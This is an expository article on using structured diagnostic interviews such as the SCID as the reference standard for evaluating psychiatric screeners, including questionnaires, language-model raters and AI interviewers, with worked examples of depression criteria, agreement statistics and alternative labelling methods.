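# Structured Diagnostic Interviews as the Reference Standard for Automated Psychiatric Screening

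## How a structured interview produces a diagnosis

A structured diagnostic interview is a set of questions and scoring rules that an interviewer uses to decide whether a person has a mental disorder. Researchers use these interviews to choose patients for clinical trials, estimate how common disorders are, and evaluate quicker tests. A questionnaire, a classifier trained on recorded speech, or a prompted language model can flag people who may be depressed. To measure how well such a screener works, researchers usually interview the same people and count how often the two results agree. The interview is then the reference standard, the method whose result is treated as the true diagnosis. Each person's present-or-absent diagnosis from the interview is the reference label.

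Psychiatry uses an interview for this purpose because no laboratory test or brain scan can establish whether someone has major depression, whereas pathologists can check a cancer screener against a biopsy. A psychiatric screener therefore has to be compared with a person's judgement, made under rules. The best-known interview is the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID). *Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5-Clinician Version*, an entry in the Rehab Measures Database, an online guide to clinical measures, describes it as the gold standard for diagnosing mental health conditions and gives that as the reason researchers validate other measures against it. The interview's developers are more guarded, writing in the *User's Guide for the SCID-5-RV* (First, Williams and colleagues, 2015) that a gold standard for psychiatric diagnosis "remains elusive".

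### From the manual to the interview

The rules come from the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Its third edition, in 1980, gave explicit criteria for nearly all mental disorders. Before then, researchers had used several competing sets of criteria. The fourth edition (DSM-IV) followed in 1994 and the fifth (DSM-5) in 2013. For each disorder, the manual has a criterion set, a list of conditions a person must meet. It covers the symptoms, how long they last, the harm they do and the other explanations that would rule out the diagnosis.

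Three criteria define a major depressive episode. Criterion A lists nine symptoms and requires at least five during the same two weeks, as a change from how the person was before. At least one must be either depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. Criterion B requires that the symptoms cause clinically significant distress or impairment, and Criterion C excludes symptoms caused by a substance or another medical condition. Criterion A alone allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two people who meet it may have only one symptom in common.

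Work on the SCID began in 1983 because the new criteria were spreading through psychiatric research. Each page has three columns, with the interviewer's questions on the left, the DSM criterion that each question assesses in the middle, and the ratings on the right. The layout reflects the instrument's main principle, that the interviewer rates the criterion and not the answer. The SCID is semi-structured because the questions are set, but a trained interviewer may ask follow-up questions and judges whether each criterion is met.

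### One person through the depression module

First and colleagues supply practice cases in which one trainee plays the patient and another conducts the interview. One fictional patient is a divorced 50-year-old truck driver who has been depressed for six months. He has missed so much work that he may lose his job, and on some days he sits on the edge of his bed and stares at the floor, unable to move. He went through a similar period ten years ago, during his divorce, and felt well in between.

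An interviewer would normally learn this much in the Overview, the opening 20 to 30 minutes of mostly open-ended questions about the person's life, work, treatment, current troubles, and use of alcohol and drugs. By the end, the interviewer should have a list of tentative diagnoses to confirm or reject. The modules then cover the diagnoses in order, starting with mood episodes and then psychotic symptoms. The interviewer decides which mood disorder the person has only after assessing both.

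The interviewer opens the depression module with a set question, asking whether, since a date one month ago, there has been a period when the person felt depressed or down for most of the day, nearly every day. The interviewer must ask it as written, because even a small improvement in the wording may change its meaning. If the person has already given the answer, as the truck driver has, the interviewer doesn't have to ask the question as written, but must still confirm that the low mood lasted most of the day, nearly every day, for two full weeks before recording the symptom as present. The questions that follow all refer to those two weeks.

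The interviewer then rates each symptom. A 3 means the criterion is met, a 2 means the person falls just short of it (for example, ten days of low mood when the manual requires fourteen), a 1 means the symptom is absent, and a question mark means there is not enough information. A "yes" alone is rarely enough for a 3. If a person reports trouble concentrating, the interviewer asks what they have trouble concentrating on and compares the reply with the wording of the criterion. The rating may also contradict the answer. First and colleagues give the example of a stoic elderly patient who denies being depressed while the nursing home staff report continuous tears, and they allow a 3 for depressed mood on the staff's evidence. Conversely, someone who has always slept badly may truthfully say yes to insomnia, but the symptom counts only if their sleep became worse during the episode.

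The truck driver's answers lead to these ratings:

| Symptom (Criterion A) | What he reports | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Depressed mood | Persistent depression | 3 |
| 2. Loss of interest or pleasure | Yes | 3 |
| 3. Change in appetite or weight | No appetite; has lost 20 pounds | 3 |
| 4. Sleep disturbance | Two hours to fall asleep, then awake at 5 a.m. | 3 |
| 5. Agitation or slowing, visible to others | Not agitated, but severely slowed | 3 |
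| 6. Fatigue | Yes | 3 |
| 7. Worthlessness or excessive guilt | Not worthless, but very guilty | 3 |
| 8. Poor concentration or indecision | No | 1 |
| 9. Thoughts of death or suicide | No | 1 |

To rate the seventh row, the interviewer has to probe. The trainee who plays the patient is instructed to say only that he feels guilty until the interviewer asks for details. Ordinary regret about being a burden to others would not meet the criterion. When the interviewer asks for an example, the patient says that his son has a serious drug problem and that he is convinced he caused it by being on the road when the boy was small. The interviewer rates the row 3 because this guilt is excessive.

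His seven symptoms exceed the threshold of five and include both core symptoms. If he had had neither core symptom, a skip rule would have sent the interviewer from the current episode to past ones. The count depends on accurate ratings, and First and colleagues list mistakes that interviewers commonly make. Many don't check that each symptom was present nearly every day, or don't establish a clear two-week period. They advise asking "Was that true nearly every day during this period?" after each symptom, even when it becomes tedious. The only exception is suicidal thoughts, because a single attempt is enough.

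The interviewer next decides whether the impairment is clinically significant, as Criterion B requires. This is easy for the truck driver, who cannot work and has cut himself off from his friends. The decision is often harder in other cases, because DSM-5 gives no guidance on how much impairment is enough and leaves the interviewer to judge.

For Criterion C, the interviewer asks whether, just before the depression began, he was physically ill, taking any medication, or drinking or using drugs. The depression may have begun months before the two-week window. He was in good health and had not started any new medication or substance, so the criterion is met and the rating is again a 3. The criterion is worded as a double negative, which regularly confuses beginners; a 3 means that *no* illness or substance is to blame. When there is a possible cause, the interviewer has to judge whether it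 can produce depression and whether the two rose and fell together. The evidence is often too thin for a confident decision, so First and colleagues recommend that each study set its own policy on how much evidence it requires before it attributes symptoms to a medical or substance cause. Two studies that follow this advice could therefore label the same patient differently.

With A, B and C all rated 3, the man has a current major depressive episode. He does not yet have a diagnosis, because a depressive episode can also occur in bipolar disorder or in a psychotic illness. The interviewer then asks about mania. The man says he has been irritable for most of the day, but he has not had the unusual energy that a manic episode requires, so he does not meet the criteria for one. He also says yes to two of the questions on psychosis. He says that people pay special attention to him, because they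 keep asking why he is not at work, and he believes that he has seriously harmed his son. The interviewer counts neither answer as a delusion, judging that his guilt, though excessive enough to be a symptom of depression, is not a loss of contact with reality.

The interviewer records the final code only in the later module on mood disorders. The code is for major depressive disorder, recurrent and severe, without psychotic features, with added notes for anxious distress and melancholic features. "Recurrent" refers to the episode ten years earlier. The interviewer enters the diagnosis on a summary sheet, which marks each disorder as absent, subthreshold or present. An interviewer who disagrees with the result may write a different opinion at the end of the sheet but may not change the SCID diagnosis, which has to follow from the ratings.

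A study that tests a screener usually keeps very little of this detail. It records only a yes or no for each person, so depression is marked "absent" both for someone with four symptoms and for someone with none.

### Versions and interviewers

Each version of the SCID follows an edition of the DSM. The first published version, in 1990, was for DSM-III-R, a revision of the third edition. The DSM-IV version, finalized in 1996, came in a detailed research form and a shorter clinician form. The DSM-5 version keeps both, as the SCID-5-RV and the SCID-5-CV, and adds the SCID-5-CT for clinical trials. The nine symptoms of depression hardly changed between DSM-IV and DSM-5, but DSM-5 dropped a rule that generally excluded a diagnosis of depression in the first two months after a bereavement. A recently bereaved person's label can therefore depend on which edition the interview follows.

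The research version covers the most disorders and comes as a set of separate files. First and colleagues stress that it has no ready-made form, so researchers have to assemble their own and may remove disorders or change the route through the questions. Readers therefore can't tell which parts the interviewers asked just from knowing that a study "used the SCID". The clinician version is a bound booklet covering the disorders that clinicians see most often. For some others, such as eating disorders, it replaces the full criteria with screening questions. Its ratings are also simpler. According to the Rehab Measures Database, a minus sign covers both absent and subthreshold symptoms, so the rating of a symptom doesn't show which of the two it was.

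An interviewer's experience matters more than their title. Columbia Psychiatry, where the SCID's authors work, sets no minimum degree in its *FAQ*. Ideally, the interviewer could carry out a diagnostic evaluation without a script. Non-clinicians can also learn to give the SCID if they have comprehensive diagnostic experience with the population under study, and people with less clinical experience generally need more training. The core research version takes 45 minutes to two hours, and longer with complicated histories. The skilled time this requires is a large part of why people want a screener.

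### Current and lifetime diagnoses

For most disorders, the research version determines whether the person has ever met the criteria (a lifetime diagnosis) and whether they meet them now (a current diagnosis). "Current" means the past month for major depression, six months for phobias and generalised anxiety, twelve months for substance use disorders and two years for persistent depressive disorder. For depression, the interviewer asks about a current episode first and asks about past episodes only if there is no current one, since a current diagnosis also counts as a lifetime diagnosis.

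First and colleagues are inconsistent about when a depressive episode counts as current. Their general account of time frames includes an episode that began five weeks ago and partly lifted after two. Their instructions for major depressive disorder would exclude it, because they require the full two weeks of symptoms to fall within the past four, and only one of them does. This discrepancy will affect few people, but treatment affects many more. Interviewers rate symptoms as they are, without allowing for what would happen if the person stopped taking medication. A patient whose depression has lifted completely on an antidepressant and stayed away for months therefore has a lifetime diagnosis but no current one.

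The choice between current and lifetime diagnoses matters a great deal when the interview supplies reference labels. A screener that detects current low mood will appear to miss many cases if the labels are lifetime diagnoses, because many of those people are well on the day of the test.

### Fully structured interviews and questionnaires

In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads each question word for word and records the reply without interpreting it. The main example is the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI), which the World Health Organization developed for large population surveys. Trained lay interviewers can give it, and a computer program derives the diagnoses from the answers. The Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview (MINI) consists mostly of yes-or-no questions and often takes about 15 minutes. Researchers use it widely in clinical trials.

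In the SCID, the interviewer decides whether a symptom is present after hearing examples. A fully structured interview leaves most of that decision to the respondent, who has to work out what "excessive guilt" or "nearly every day" means and whether it applies. The QuickSCID-5, a fully structured relative of the SCID from the same publisher, illustrates the tradeoff. According to American Psychiatric Association Publishing's *About the SCID-5*, it consists almost entirely of closed questions and usually takes 30 minutes or less, and any clinician can give it, including one still in training. The publisher acknowledges that the QuickSCID-5 may produce more false positives than the standard SCID, and restricts it to screening for psychotic symptoms because, in its view, nobody should diagnose a disorder such as schizophrenia from yes-or-no answers.

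Questionnaires remove the interviewer entirely. The most common one for depression is the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), which Robert Spitzer and Janet Williams, two of the SCID's authors, developed with Kurt Kroenke. Its nine items match the nine DSM symptoms of depression. The person marks how often each has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. The usual cutoff for possible depression is a total of 10 or more. The PHQ-8 leaves out the item on thoughts of death or self-harm, mainly for surveys in which nobody could follow up a worrying answer, so its total ranges from 0 to 24.

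Both questionnaires add up symptom ratings but don't make a diagnosis. The truck driver would score about 21 on either of them. So might a person whose thyroid disease explains the same complaints, or one with a history of mania, but an interviewer would not diagnose major depressive disorder in either of those two people. Scores near the cut-off can also mislead. Someone who marks five symptoms as present "more than half the days" reaches 10, though none of those symptoms meets the DSM requirement of nearly every day. Researchers therefore assess the accuracy of a PHQ cut-off by comparing it with an interview. For the same reason, a screener trained to reproduce PHQ scores has learned to predict questionnaire results rather than diagnoses.

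### Measuring agreement

Suppose that 200 people complete a screener and then a SCID, and that the interviewers find current major depression in 40 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Interview: present | Interview: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screener flags | 34 | 24 | 58 |
| Screener clears | 6 | 136 | 142 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder whom the screener flags, here 34 of 40, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom the screener clears, here 136 of 160, also 85%. Calculating each figure from a single column of the table treats the interview's results as correct. If some of those results are wrong, the two figures describe only the screener's apparent accuracy.

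A doctor with a flagged patient wants to know how likely it is that the patient has the disorder. This is the positive predictive value, calculated along the row as 34 of 58, or 59%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of the disorder, 136 of 142, or 96%. Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disorder is. If the same screener, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a population in which 5% of people are depressed instead of 20%, the positive predictive value would fall to 23%, and more than three in four flags would be false alarms.

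Cohen's kappa (κ) is a measure of agreement between two sets of diagnoses beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed proportion of agreement and p_e the proportion to expect by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the table, the two methods agree on 34 + 136 of 200 people, so p_o is 0.85. According to the totals, the screener flags 29% of people and the interview 20%. Two unrelated procedures with those rates would agree on "present" for 0.29 × 0.20 of the group and on "absent" for 0.71 × 0.80, so chance agreement is 0.626. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.626) / (1 − 0.626), or 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

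Kappa measures agreement without taking either result as the truth, which makes it the natural statistic for comparing two interviews of the same person. Like predictive values, it has the weakness of varying with prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, the same sensitivity and specificity give a kappa of only 0.31. There is no settled scale for interpreting kappa, so the number is a safer guide than the label attached to it. First and colleagues call values above 0.70 good, those from 0.50 to 0.70 fair and anything lower poor, whereas the Rehab Measures Database grades a kappa of 0.69 between repeated interviews as poor.

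## The case for the interview as the reference standard

Researchers have no laboratory test to check a psychiatric screener against. They can instead use a clinician's ordinary diagnosis, a questionnaire score, a person's own report of an earlier diagnosis, a simulated patient, or a structured interview. Supporters of the interview argue that it has fewer faults than the other options and that its faults are easier to find.

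### The disagreement that led to structured interviews

In 1961 Morton Kramer, of the US National Institute of Mental Health, compared mental hospital admissions in the United States and Britain. In most age groups, the American rate for schizophrenia was about five times the British rate. Cooper and Sartorius (2003) recall in *Remembering Robert Kendell*, a tribute to a colleague, that hardly anyone who knew both countries thought the patients could differ so much. More likely, American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia in almost everyone who was seriously ill.

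The US–UK Diagnostic Project, whose first phase ran from 1966 to 1971, tested this explanation. Its researchers assessed consecutive admissions to one state hospital in the US and one mental hospital in England, and diagnosed them independently of the hospitals. Cooper and colleagues reported in 1969 that the project's diagnoses for the two groups were more alike than the hospitals' diagnoses were. Much of the gap therefore came from differences in how the hospitals' psychiatrists diagnosed patients, though the team concluded that the patients differed somewhat too.

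In a second study, reported in 1971, Kendell and colleagues showed large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries the same videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English. Differences between patients therefore could not explain differences in diagnosis, yet the two audiences disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists called depressive illness, along with some cases of mania, neurosis and personality disorder.

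The project also suggested a remedy. The national differences shrank when psychiatrists used the same standardised interview and criteria, according to *The psychiatric interview*, a paper critical of how psychiatry came to use structured interviews. Cooper thought the results gave a final push to a change already under way because many American psychiatrists were frustrated with psychoanalysis. Kendell had met Robert Spitzer in New York during the project and later advised some of the groups drafting DSM-III. Spitzer, later an author of the SCID, argued for standardisation in a polemic called "Are clinicians still necessary?", which *Does method matter?* (2023) cites as one of the origins of structured interviewing. Segal, Hersen and colleagues (1993) credit the combination of written criteria and structured interviews with making diagnoses more reliable.

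### How doctors diagnose without an interview

Doctors still disagree about psychiatric diagnoses, even though they now have explicit criteria. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry to diagnose two written cases each, assigned at random from a set of nine. The doctors came from 19 countries in Europe and South America that use ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. The researchers wrote seven of the cases to meet ICD-10 criteria and adapted the other two from a published casebook.

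Two doctors who read the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. It is on the same scale as kappa but allows for many raters who each judge only some of the cases. The doctors matched the reference diagnosis, which experts had agreed on beforehand, in 66% of their assessments. Experience made little difference. Alpha was 0.50 among psychiatrists and 0.45 among trainees, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

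These averages hide large differences between the cases. The doctors agreed with the reference diagnosis 94% of the time for bipolar disorder, 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 88% for depression. For the three cases of schizophrenia, the figures were 37%, 43% and 54%, and in one of these cases more doctors chose OCD than schizophrenia. The overall alpha therefore overstates the problem for anyone who wants labels for a depression screener. Even so, 17% of doctors diagnosed depression in a case written to show an anxiety disorder.

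The doctors read vignettes rather than seeing patients. Boberg and colleagues argue that agreement in ordinary practice is probably lower, because every doctor in the study received the same information, already selected for relevance. In a clinic, however, a doctor can ask about anything unclear. The researchers also didn't tell the doctors to work through the criteria, and no comparison group used a structured method. The study shows that ordinary diagnosis makes a poor reference label for some disorders, but it can't show how much an interview would improve that label.

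The doctors' errors give a reason to expect some improvement from a structured interview. Many of the doctors seem to have focused on a striking feature, such as obsessions, and given too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which take priority under ICD-10. An interviewer using the full SCID has to ask about psychosis before deciding which mood disorder a person has, even if the answer seems obvious.

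### What the structure adds

Clinicians can disagree because they ask different questions or apply different rules to the same answers. The SCID's set questions reduce the first kind of disagreement, and its written criteria reduce the second. Some disagreement of both kinds remains because the interviewer still chooses the follow-up questions and judges the replies.

Interviewers can also be taught the method. Columbia Psychiatry's SCID laboratory develops training materials as well as the interview, and Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, which publishes the Rehab Measures Database, lists a training course as a requirement.

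Other people can then check the interviewer's ratings. If a supervisor listens to a recording of the truck driver's interview and decides that his guilt is only ordinary regret, the supervisor can change the 3 in that row to a 1. The driver still has six symptoms, one more than he needs for the diagnosis, so his label stays the same. For a patient with exactly five symptoms, the same correction would remove the diagnosis. A reviewer cannot make this check from a hospital record that says only "depression".

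### Questionnaire scores

A PHQ score takes a few minutes and needs no clinician, which makes it a convenient label for an AI screener. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, shows that such a label leaves questions unanswered. Lin tested 880 automated raters, each combining one of 11 open language models with a particular instruction, answer format and scoring rule, on the same 189 transcripts. The transcripts come from DAIC-WOZ, a research collection of conversations between volunteers and an animated interviewer controlled by a human operator. These conversations are called clinical interviews, but the labels come from a PHQ-8 that each volunteer completed beforehand. On that questionnaire, 30% of the volunteers reached the usual cut-off of 10.

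The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in the symptom scores, while stable differences between the volunteers explained only 10.5%. Lin then looked at the 540 raters that ranked people reasonably well, with an AUC of at least 0.70. These raters gave a person above the PHQ-8 cut-off a higher score than a person below it at least 70% of the time. On average, two of them picked at random still gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of the volunteers. Like the disagreement over the videotapes, this disagreement does not depend on the labels. Lin used models with up to 21 billion parameters, and larger ones may vary less.

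The labels matter for deciding what the models detected. The volunteers also completed a questionnaire on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and their scores correlated at 0.84 with their PHQ-8 scores. Only 4% of the raters tracked the PHQ-8 significantly more closely than they tracked the PTSD score. The models may have been responding to general distress, but the two sets of scores were too similar for Lin to tell whether a model could separate the disorders. Among people below the PHQ-8 cut-off, the raters flagged those with more PTSD symptoms more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted, which hints that the models did not separate the two.

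A structured interview would apply separate criteria to depression and PTSD, so researchers could find people who have only depression or only PTSD and see whether a model can distinguish the two groups. It would not remove this overlap, because many people have both disorders.

Lin also had each model flag the same number of people as the PHQ-8. Reasonably accurate models then disagreed with one another on 18% of the volunteers and with the PHQ-8 on 24%, so they shared some of their disagreements with the questionnaire. The models could have made the same errors, or the questionnaire could have put those people on the wrong side of the cut-off. Lin had no diagnoses to check which was true.

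Questionnaire answers contain some errors. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, looked for them among users of Ash, an app in which people discuss their mental health with a chatbot. They trained a model to predict PHQ-9 scores from a user's first week of conversation. On 422 held-out users, it reached an AUC of 0.88 at the cut-off of 10. They then had a second language model compare 750 users' questionnaires with their conversations. In 10.1% of cases, it found a passage that directly contradicted the score. For example, someone might report no trouble sleeping on the form but describe insomnia in the chat. The study also found that 7.1% of users gave the same answer to all nine questions, which can be a sign of carelessness.

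The rate of contradictions was 33.3% among users with minimal scores (0 to 4). But only about 3% of the users in the study scored that low, so a random sample of 750 would include roughly 24 of them, and the 33.3% would represent about eight people. Some of the contradictions may be real changes, because users filled in the form before the week of conversation. Tieleman and colleagues work for the company that makes Ash, which benefits if the errors are in the labels rather than its model.

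The model placed only one of the 29 test users with minimal scores in the correct band and overestimated all the others. This may have happened because its training data contained few mild cases, or because some of those users were more depressed than they reported. Interviewing the 29 users would have helped to decide between these explanations.

Agreement with PHQ labels can show that a model reproduces what people report on the form, which is useful to a clinic that wants scores for patients who don't fill it in. But a high score is not a diagnosis, so this agreement doesn't establish that the model finds people with a depressive disorder.

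### Self-reported diagnoses

Some researchers ask people whether a clinician has ever diagnosed them and use the answer as the reference label. Sikström, Boehme and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health*, used this label to test Alba, an AI interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Alba starts with open questions, generates a hypothesis and then checks the DSM-5 criteria one at a time. A language model then estimates the probability that the person has each of nine disorders, and the researchers counted a disorder as present at 50% or more. Of the 303 people they recruited through Prolific, an online research platform, 248 said a clinician had diagnosed them with a current disorder and 55 were healthy controls.

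For depression, Alba's sensitivity was 74% and its specificity 45%, compared with 66% and 43% for the PHQ-9. Sikström and colleagues state in their abstract that Alba agreed with the self-reported diagnoses better than the questionnaires did, but in their results section they report no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons. The published kappas are also doubtful. The published kappa for OCD is 0.89, but the reported sensitivity (89%), specificity (88%) and 32 diagnoses among 303 people imply about 0.55. The same calculation for depression gives about 0.19, not the published 0.54. For seven of the nine disorders, the published kappa is within 0.01 of the sensitivity, which suggests a mistake in the table. A 2026 review, *Emerging information technologies across the autism service and prevention continuum*, describes the results as early and in need of independent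 replication.

Even with correct statistics, the labels would make the results hard to interpret. A specificity of 45% means that Alba flagged more than half of the people who had not reported a diagnosis of depression. Some of these were presumably false alarms. Others may have been depressed people whom no doctor had diagnosed, which is plausible in a group where most people had a psychiatric disorder. The labels don't distinguish between the two. They also depend on what participants remember and on how their own doctors made the diagnosis, so they include the kind of disagreement that Boberg and colleagues measured.

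Sikström and colleagues also could not rule out that a few participants told Alba their diagnosis. Self-reported diagnoses can show that an AI interviewer roughly agrees with what clinicians have already told people, but not that it would recognise the disorder in someone who has never seen a clinician. Sikström and colleagues say a stronger study would have clinicians conduct diagnostic interviews alongside the AI's.

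### Simulated patients

Researchers who invent a patient can choose the diagnosis first, so the label is correct by definition. This approach is common in research on generative AI. Of the 79 studies reviewed in *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, 15 were on suicide risk, and 13 of those relied on simulated cases or social media posts.

In *DIPSY*, Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) created 345 simulated patients covering 23 disorders. Each patient has an invented life story and a hidden profile, based on the DSM, that lists the disorder, its symptoms and their duration. One language model plays the patient and another plays the doctor. When the doctor asks a question, the simulator finds the matching item in the profile and reveals only that item. If no item matches, the patient expresses uncertainty or denies having the problem.

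Interviews with simulated patients give researchers a precise record of how a model reached its diagnosis. With GPT 5.6 Terra playing the patients, Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 76% of interviews and Llama 3.3 70B in 41%. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had similar accuracy, at 74% and 71%, but GPT 5.4 averaged 15 turns and Gemini 3.8 Flash only seven. Real interviews could not show as exactly which facts a model failed to ask for, because nobody has a complete list of the facts about a real patient.

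Three clinical psychologists gave 46 of the conversations an average realism rating of 4.65 out of 5, but a realistic conversation can still leave out what makes diagnosis difficult. These patients are designed to fit their diagnoses and to disclose a symptom when the doctor asks about it. Someone who denies being depressed, like the nursing home patient in First and colleagues' example, would be much harder to diagnose. Every simulated patient also has a disorder, so the test can't show how often a model would diagnose a disorder in a healthy person. Testing against simulated labels can show that a model asks for the right evidence and applies the DSM's rules to it, but the model's accuracy with real patients remains unknown.

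### Whether the best available label is accurate enough

A standard can be better than the alternatives and still be inaccurate. If interviewers mislabel one person in ten, their errors will distort estimates of a screener's sensitivity and specificity, even if all other available labels are worse. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy either, as the US–UK project shows. If British psychiatrists had adopted the American concept of schizophrenia, psychiatrists in the two countries would have agreed, but both groups would have diagnosed schizophrenia in some patients whom the British considered depressed.

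According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025), DSM-III's developers lacked independent evidence, such as laboratory findings, against which to validate most diagnoses, so they concentrated on reliability and hoped that validation would follow. More than twenty years later, Kendell and Jablensky wrote in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003) that explicit rules had dramatically improved reliability, at least in research that used structured interviews, and that this success had shifted attention to whether the diagnoses were valid.

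Supporters of the interview can reply that reliability has to come first. According to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, John Helzer and colleagues argued that even valid criteria are of little use if clinicians can't agree on who meets them. If two clinicians give the same person different labels, at least one is wrong.

Defenders of the interview can also distinguish whether major depressive disorder is a well-defined illness from whether a particular person meets its criteria. A screener for DSM depression only has to answer the second question, which the interview addresses one criterion at a time. If the DSM defines the category badly, a doctor's diagnosis or a simulated profile based on the same criteria has the same fault. This is a good reply to critics who doubt the category, but it doesn't address errors that occur when an interviewer misjudges a symptom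 or a patient hides one.

A more practical objection is that the interviews take too much interviewer time. At 45 minutes to two hours each, full SCID interviews with the 422 test users of Ash would have taken between about 320 and 840 hours. The company could not have interviewed everyone whose conversations it used for training, but it would not have needed to. Developers can train a model on labels that are quicker to collect and keep the interviews for the test set. Some benchmarks for AI screeners already use SCID diagnoses as labels.

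These replies justify choosing the interview over the cheaper labels, at least for the final test of a screener. They don't show how often the interview is wrong, and neither can comparing it with weaker labels. To find out, researchers have to interview the same people twice, as in the studies combined in a 2026 meta-analysis of reliability, or compare the interview with a fuller assessment.

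## The case for correcting the interview or replacing it

People who doubt the interview's accuracy disagree about what to do. Some would keep it as the reference standard, publish how often it is wrong, and adjust the screener's results accordingly. Others want a different standard, such as a diagnosis that experts reach from months of evidence, a less structured interview, or a severity score instead of a yes-or-no diagnosis.

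### Keeping the interview and measuring its errors

An interview can produce a wrong label even when the interviewer follows every rule. Segal, Hersen and Van Hasselt (1994), in *Reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-III-R*, describe two reasons why interviewers disagree. Information variance arises when a person gives interviewers different answers. For example, someone may deny suicidal thoughts to one interviewer and admit them to another, perhaps because they trust the second more or are inconsistent. Rater variance arises when two raters score the same answer differently. One may count a person's poor concentration as a symptom, while the other thinks it falls just short.

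Either kind of interview error can count against a screener that was right. Suppose a woman has five symptoms of depression, the minimum for a diagnosis, and one of them is suicidal thoughts. She hides these thoughts from the interviewer, who finds four symptoms and records no diagnosis. She admits them to a screener on a tablet, which flags her, and the study counts a false positive. If she had hidden them from both, the screener might not have flagged her, and the study would have counted a correct result. Interview errors can therefore make a screener look worse or better than it is, and the published sensitivity and specificity don't show which has happened.

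On this view, researchers should report the label's error rates alongside the screener's accuracy, and estimate how accurate the screener would be against correct labels. They could start by interviewing some participants twice. Segal and colleagues describe a more ambitious design from Grove, who had reviewed the major reliability studies. Different interviewers see the same person after short and long intervals, and other raters score each interview. Raters of the same interview can disagree only about scoring, so any further disagreement between interviews must come from what the person said or from a real change in their condition. Segal and colleagues think the quality of the data would justify the expense.

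Correction is more practical than replacement because researchers can apply it to studies that already have SCID labels, and new studies remain comparable with old ones. But correction requires the interview's error rates, which are hard to obtain. When two interviews conflict, researchers still don't know which one is wrong, and if a patient hides heavy drinking from both interviewers, the interviews won't conflict over it and the error will go unnoticed.

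Researchers can try to estimate the interview's errors with a latent class model, which uses the pattern of agreement among several tests. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) lists this method among the options for diseases without a gold standard and mentions its use for whooping cough. Alternatively, researchers can check a sample of interviews against a fuller assessment. That requires a better standard, at least for the sample, so the proposals to replace the interview are also useful to people who would correct it.

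### Spitzer's LEAD standard

Robert Spitzer proposed such a standard, known as LEAD (Longitudinal, Expert, All Data), in 1983, in the article where he asked whether clinicians were still necessary. Later authors disagree about his answer. *The psychiatric interview* presents the article as a case for raters without clinical experience, who cost less than clinicians and would stick to the set questions. Segal and colleagues report that Spitzer concluded clinicians probably were necessary. LEAD fits their account better because it relies on clinicians' judgement.

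"Longitudinal" means that researchers follow the person before a diagnosis is made, so that later symptoms and the response to treatment can count as evidence. "Expert" means that experienced clinicians make the diagnosis. "All Data" means that they use all available information, including interviews, medical records, test results and reports from relatives or teachers.

*Diagnostic validity of the MINI-KID disorder classifications* describes each step in a Swedish study of the MINI's version for children and adolescents. The six assessors were senior psychiatrists and psychologists with an average of 24 years' experience, and they practised first on three patients' records. Six months after a patient's first visit to an outpatient clinic, two assessors noted the diagnoses from the initial assessment and then read all the notes from the six months. Each independently chose the DSM-IV diagnoses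 that best represented the period. The two then discussed their choices and went back to the record until they agreed. The team had planned for all the assessors to meet about any case a pair couldn't settle, but every pair reached agreement.

Follow-up can correct a diagnosis that nobody could have got right on the first day. If the truck driver had his first manic episode two months after his interview, his diagnosis would change from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder, though the interviewer would still have been right that he was in a depressive episode at the time. A study of a screener for current depression therefore has to be careful about which period a LEAD diagnosis covers. If a child became depressed in the fourth month, the Swedish assessors might well have diagnosed depression, and a questionnaire from the first visit would appear to have missed it.

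The method is slow and needs patients who keep coming back. *The Validity of the Screen for Child Anxiety Related Emotional Disorders Revised* included only patients whose records covered at least six months after the interview and contained either three further visits, significant information from a teacher, or an assessment by a senior clinician. *Diagnostic efficiency and validity of the DSM-oriented Child Behavior Checklist* applied the same rule, and the period that yielded new diagnostic information averaged 1.2 years. This rule excludes people who attend only once. It would also be hard to apply to a screener for the general public, since most healthy people have no psychiatric record.

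Few researchers seem to have used LEAD. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews*, a review of studies on schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, set out to include it, but searches for the term produced few results. One study that did use it, *Clinical validity and intrarater and test–retest reliability of the Structured Clinical Interview* (Osório, Loureiro and colleagues, 2019), compared LEAD diagnoses with the clinician version of the SCID-5 in 180 people.

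Teams also use the name for quite different procedures. In *Using data linkage to electronic patient records*, an English study of hospital diagnoses, a single psychiatrist read each patient's whole record and filled in a symptom checklist. The rules gave schizophrenia priority over mood disorders, so a patient with evidence of both would receive a lifetime diagnosis of schizophrenia. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, two or three psychotherapists judged each person from a structured report, and the researchers averaged their ratings instead of asking for a consensus. The same screener could have a different accuracy depending on which procedure produced the labels.

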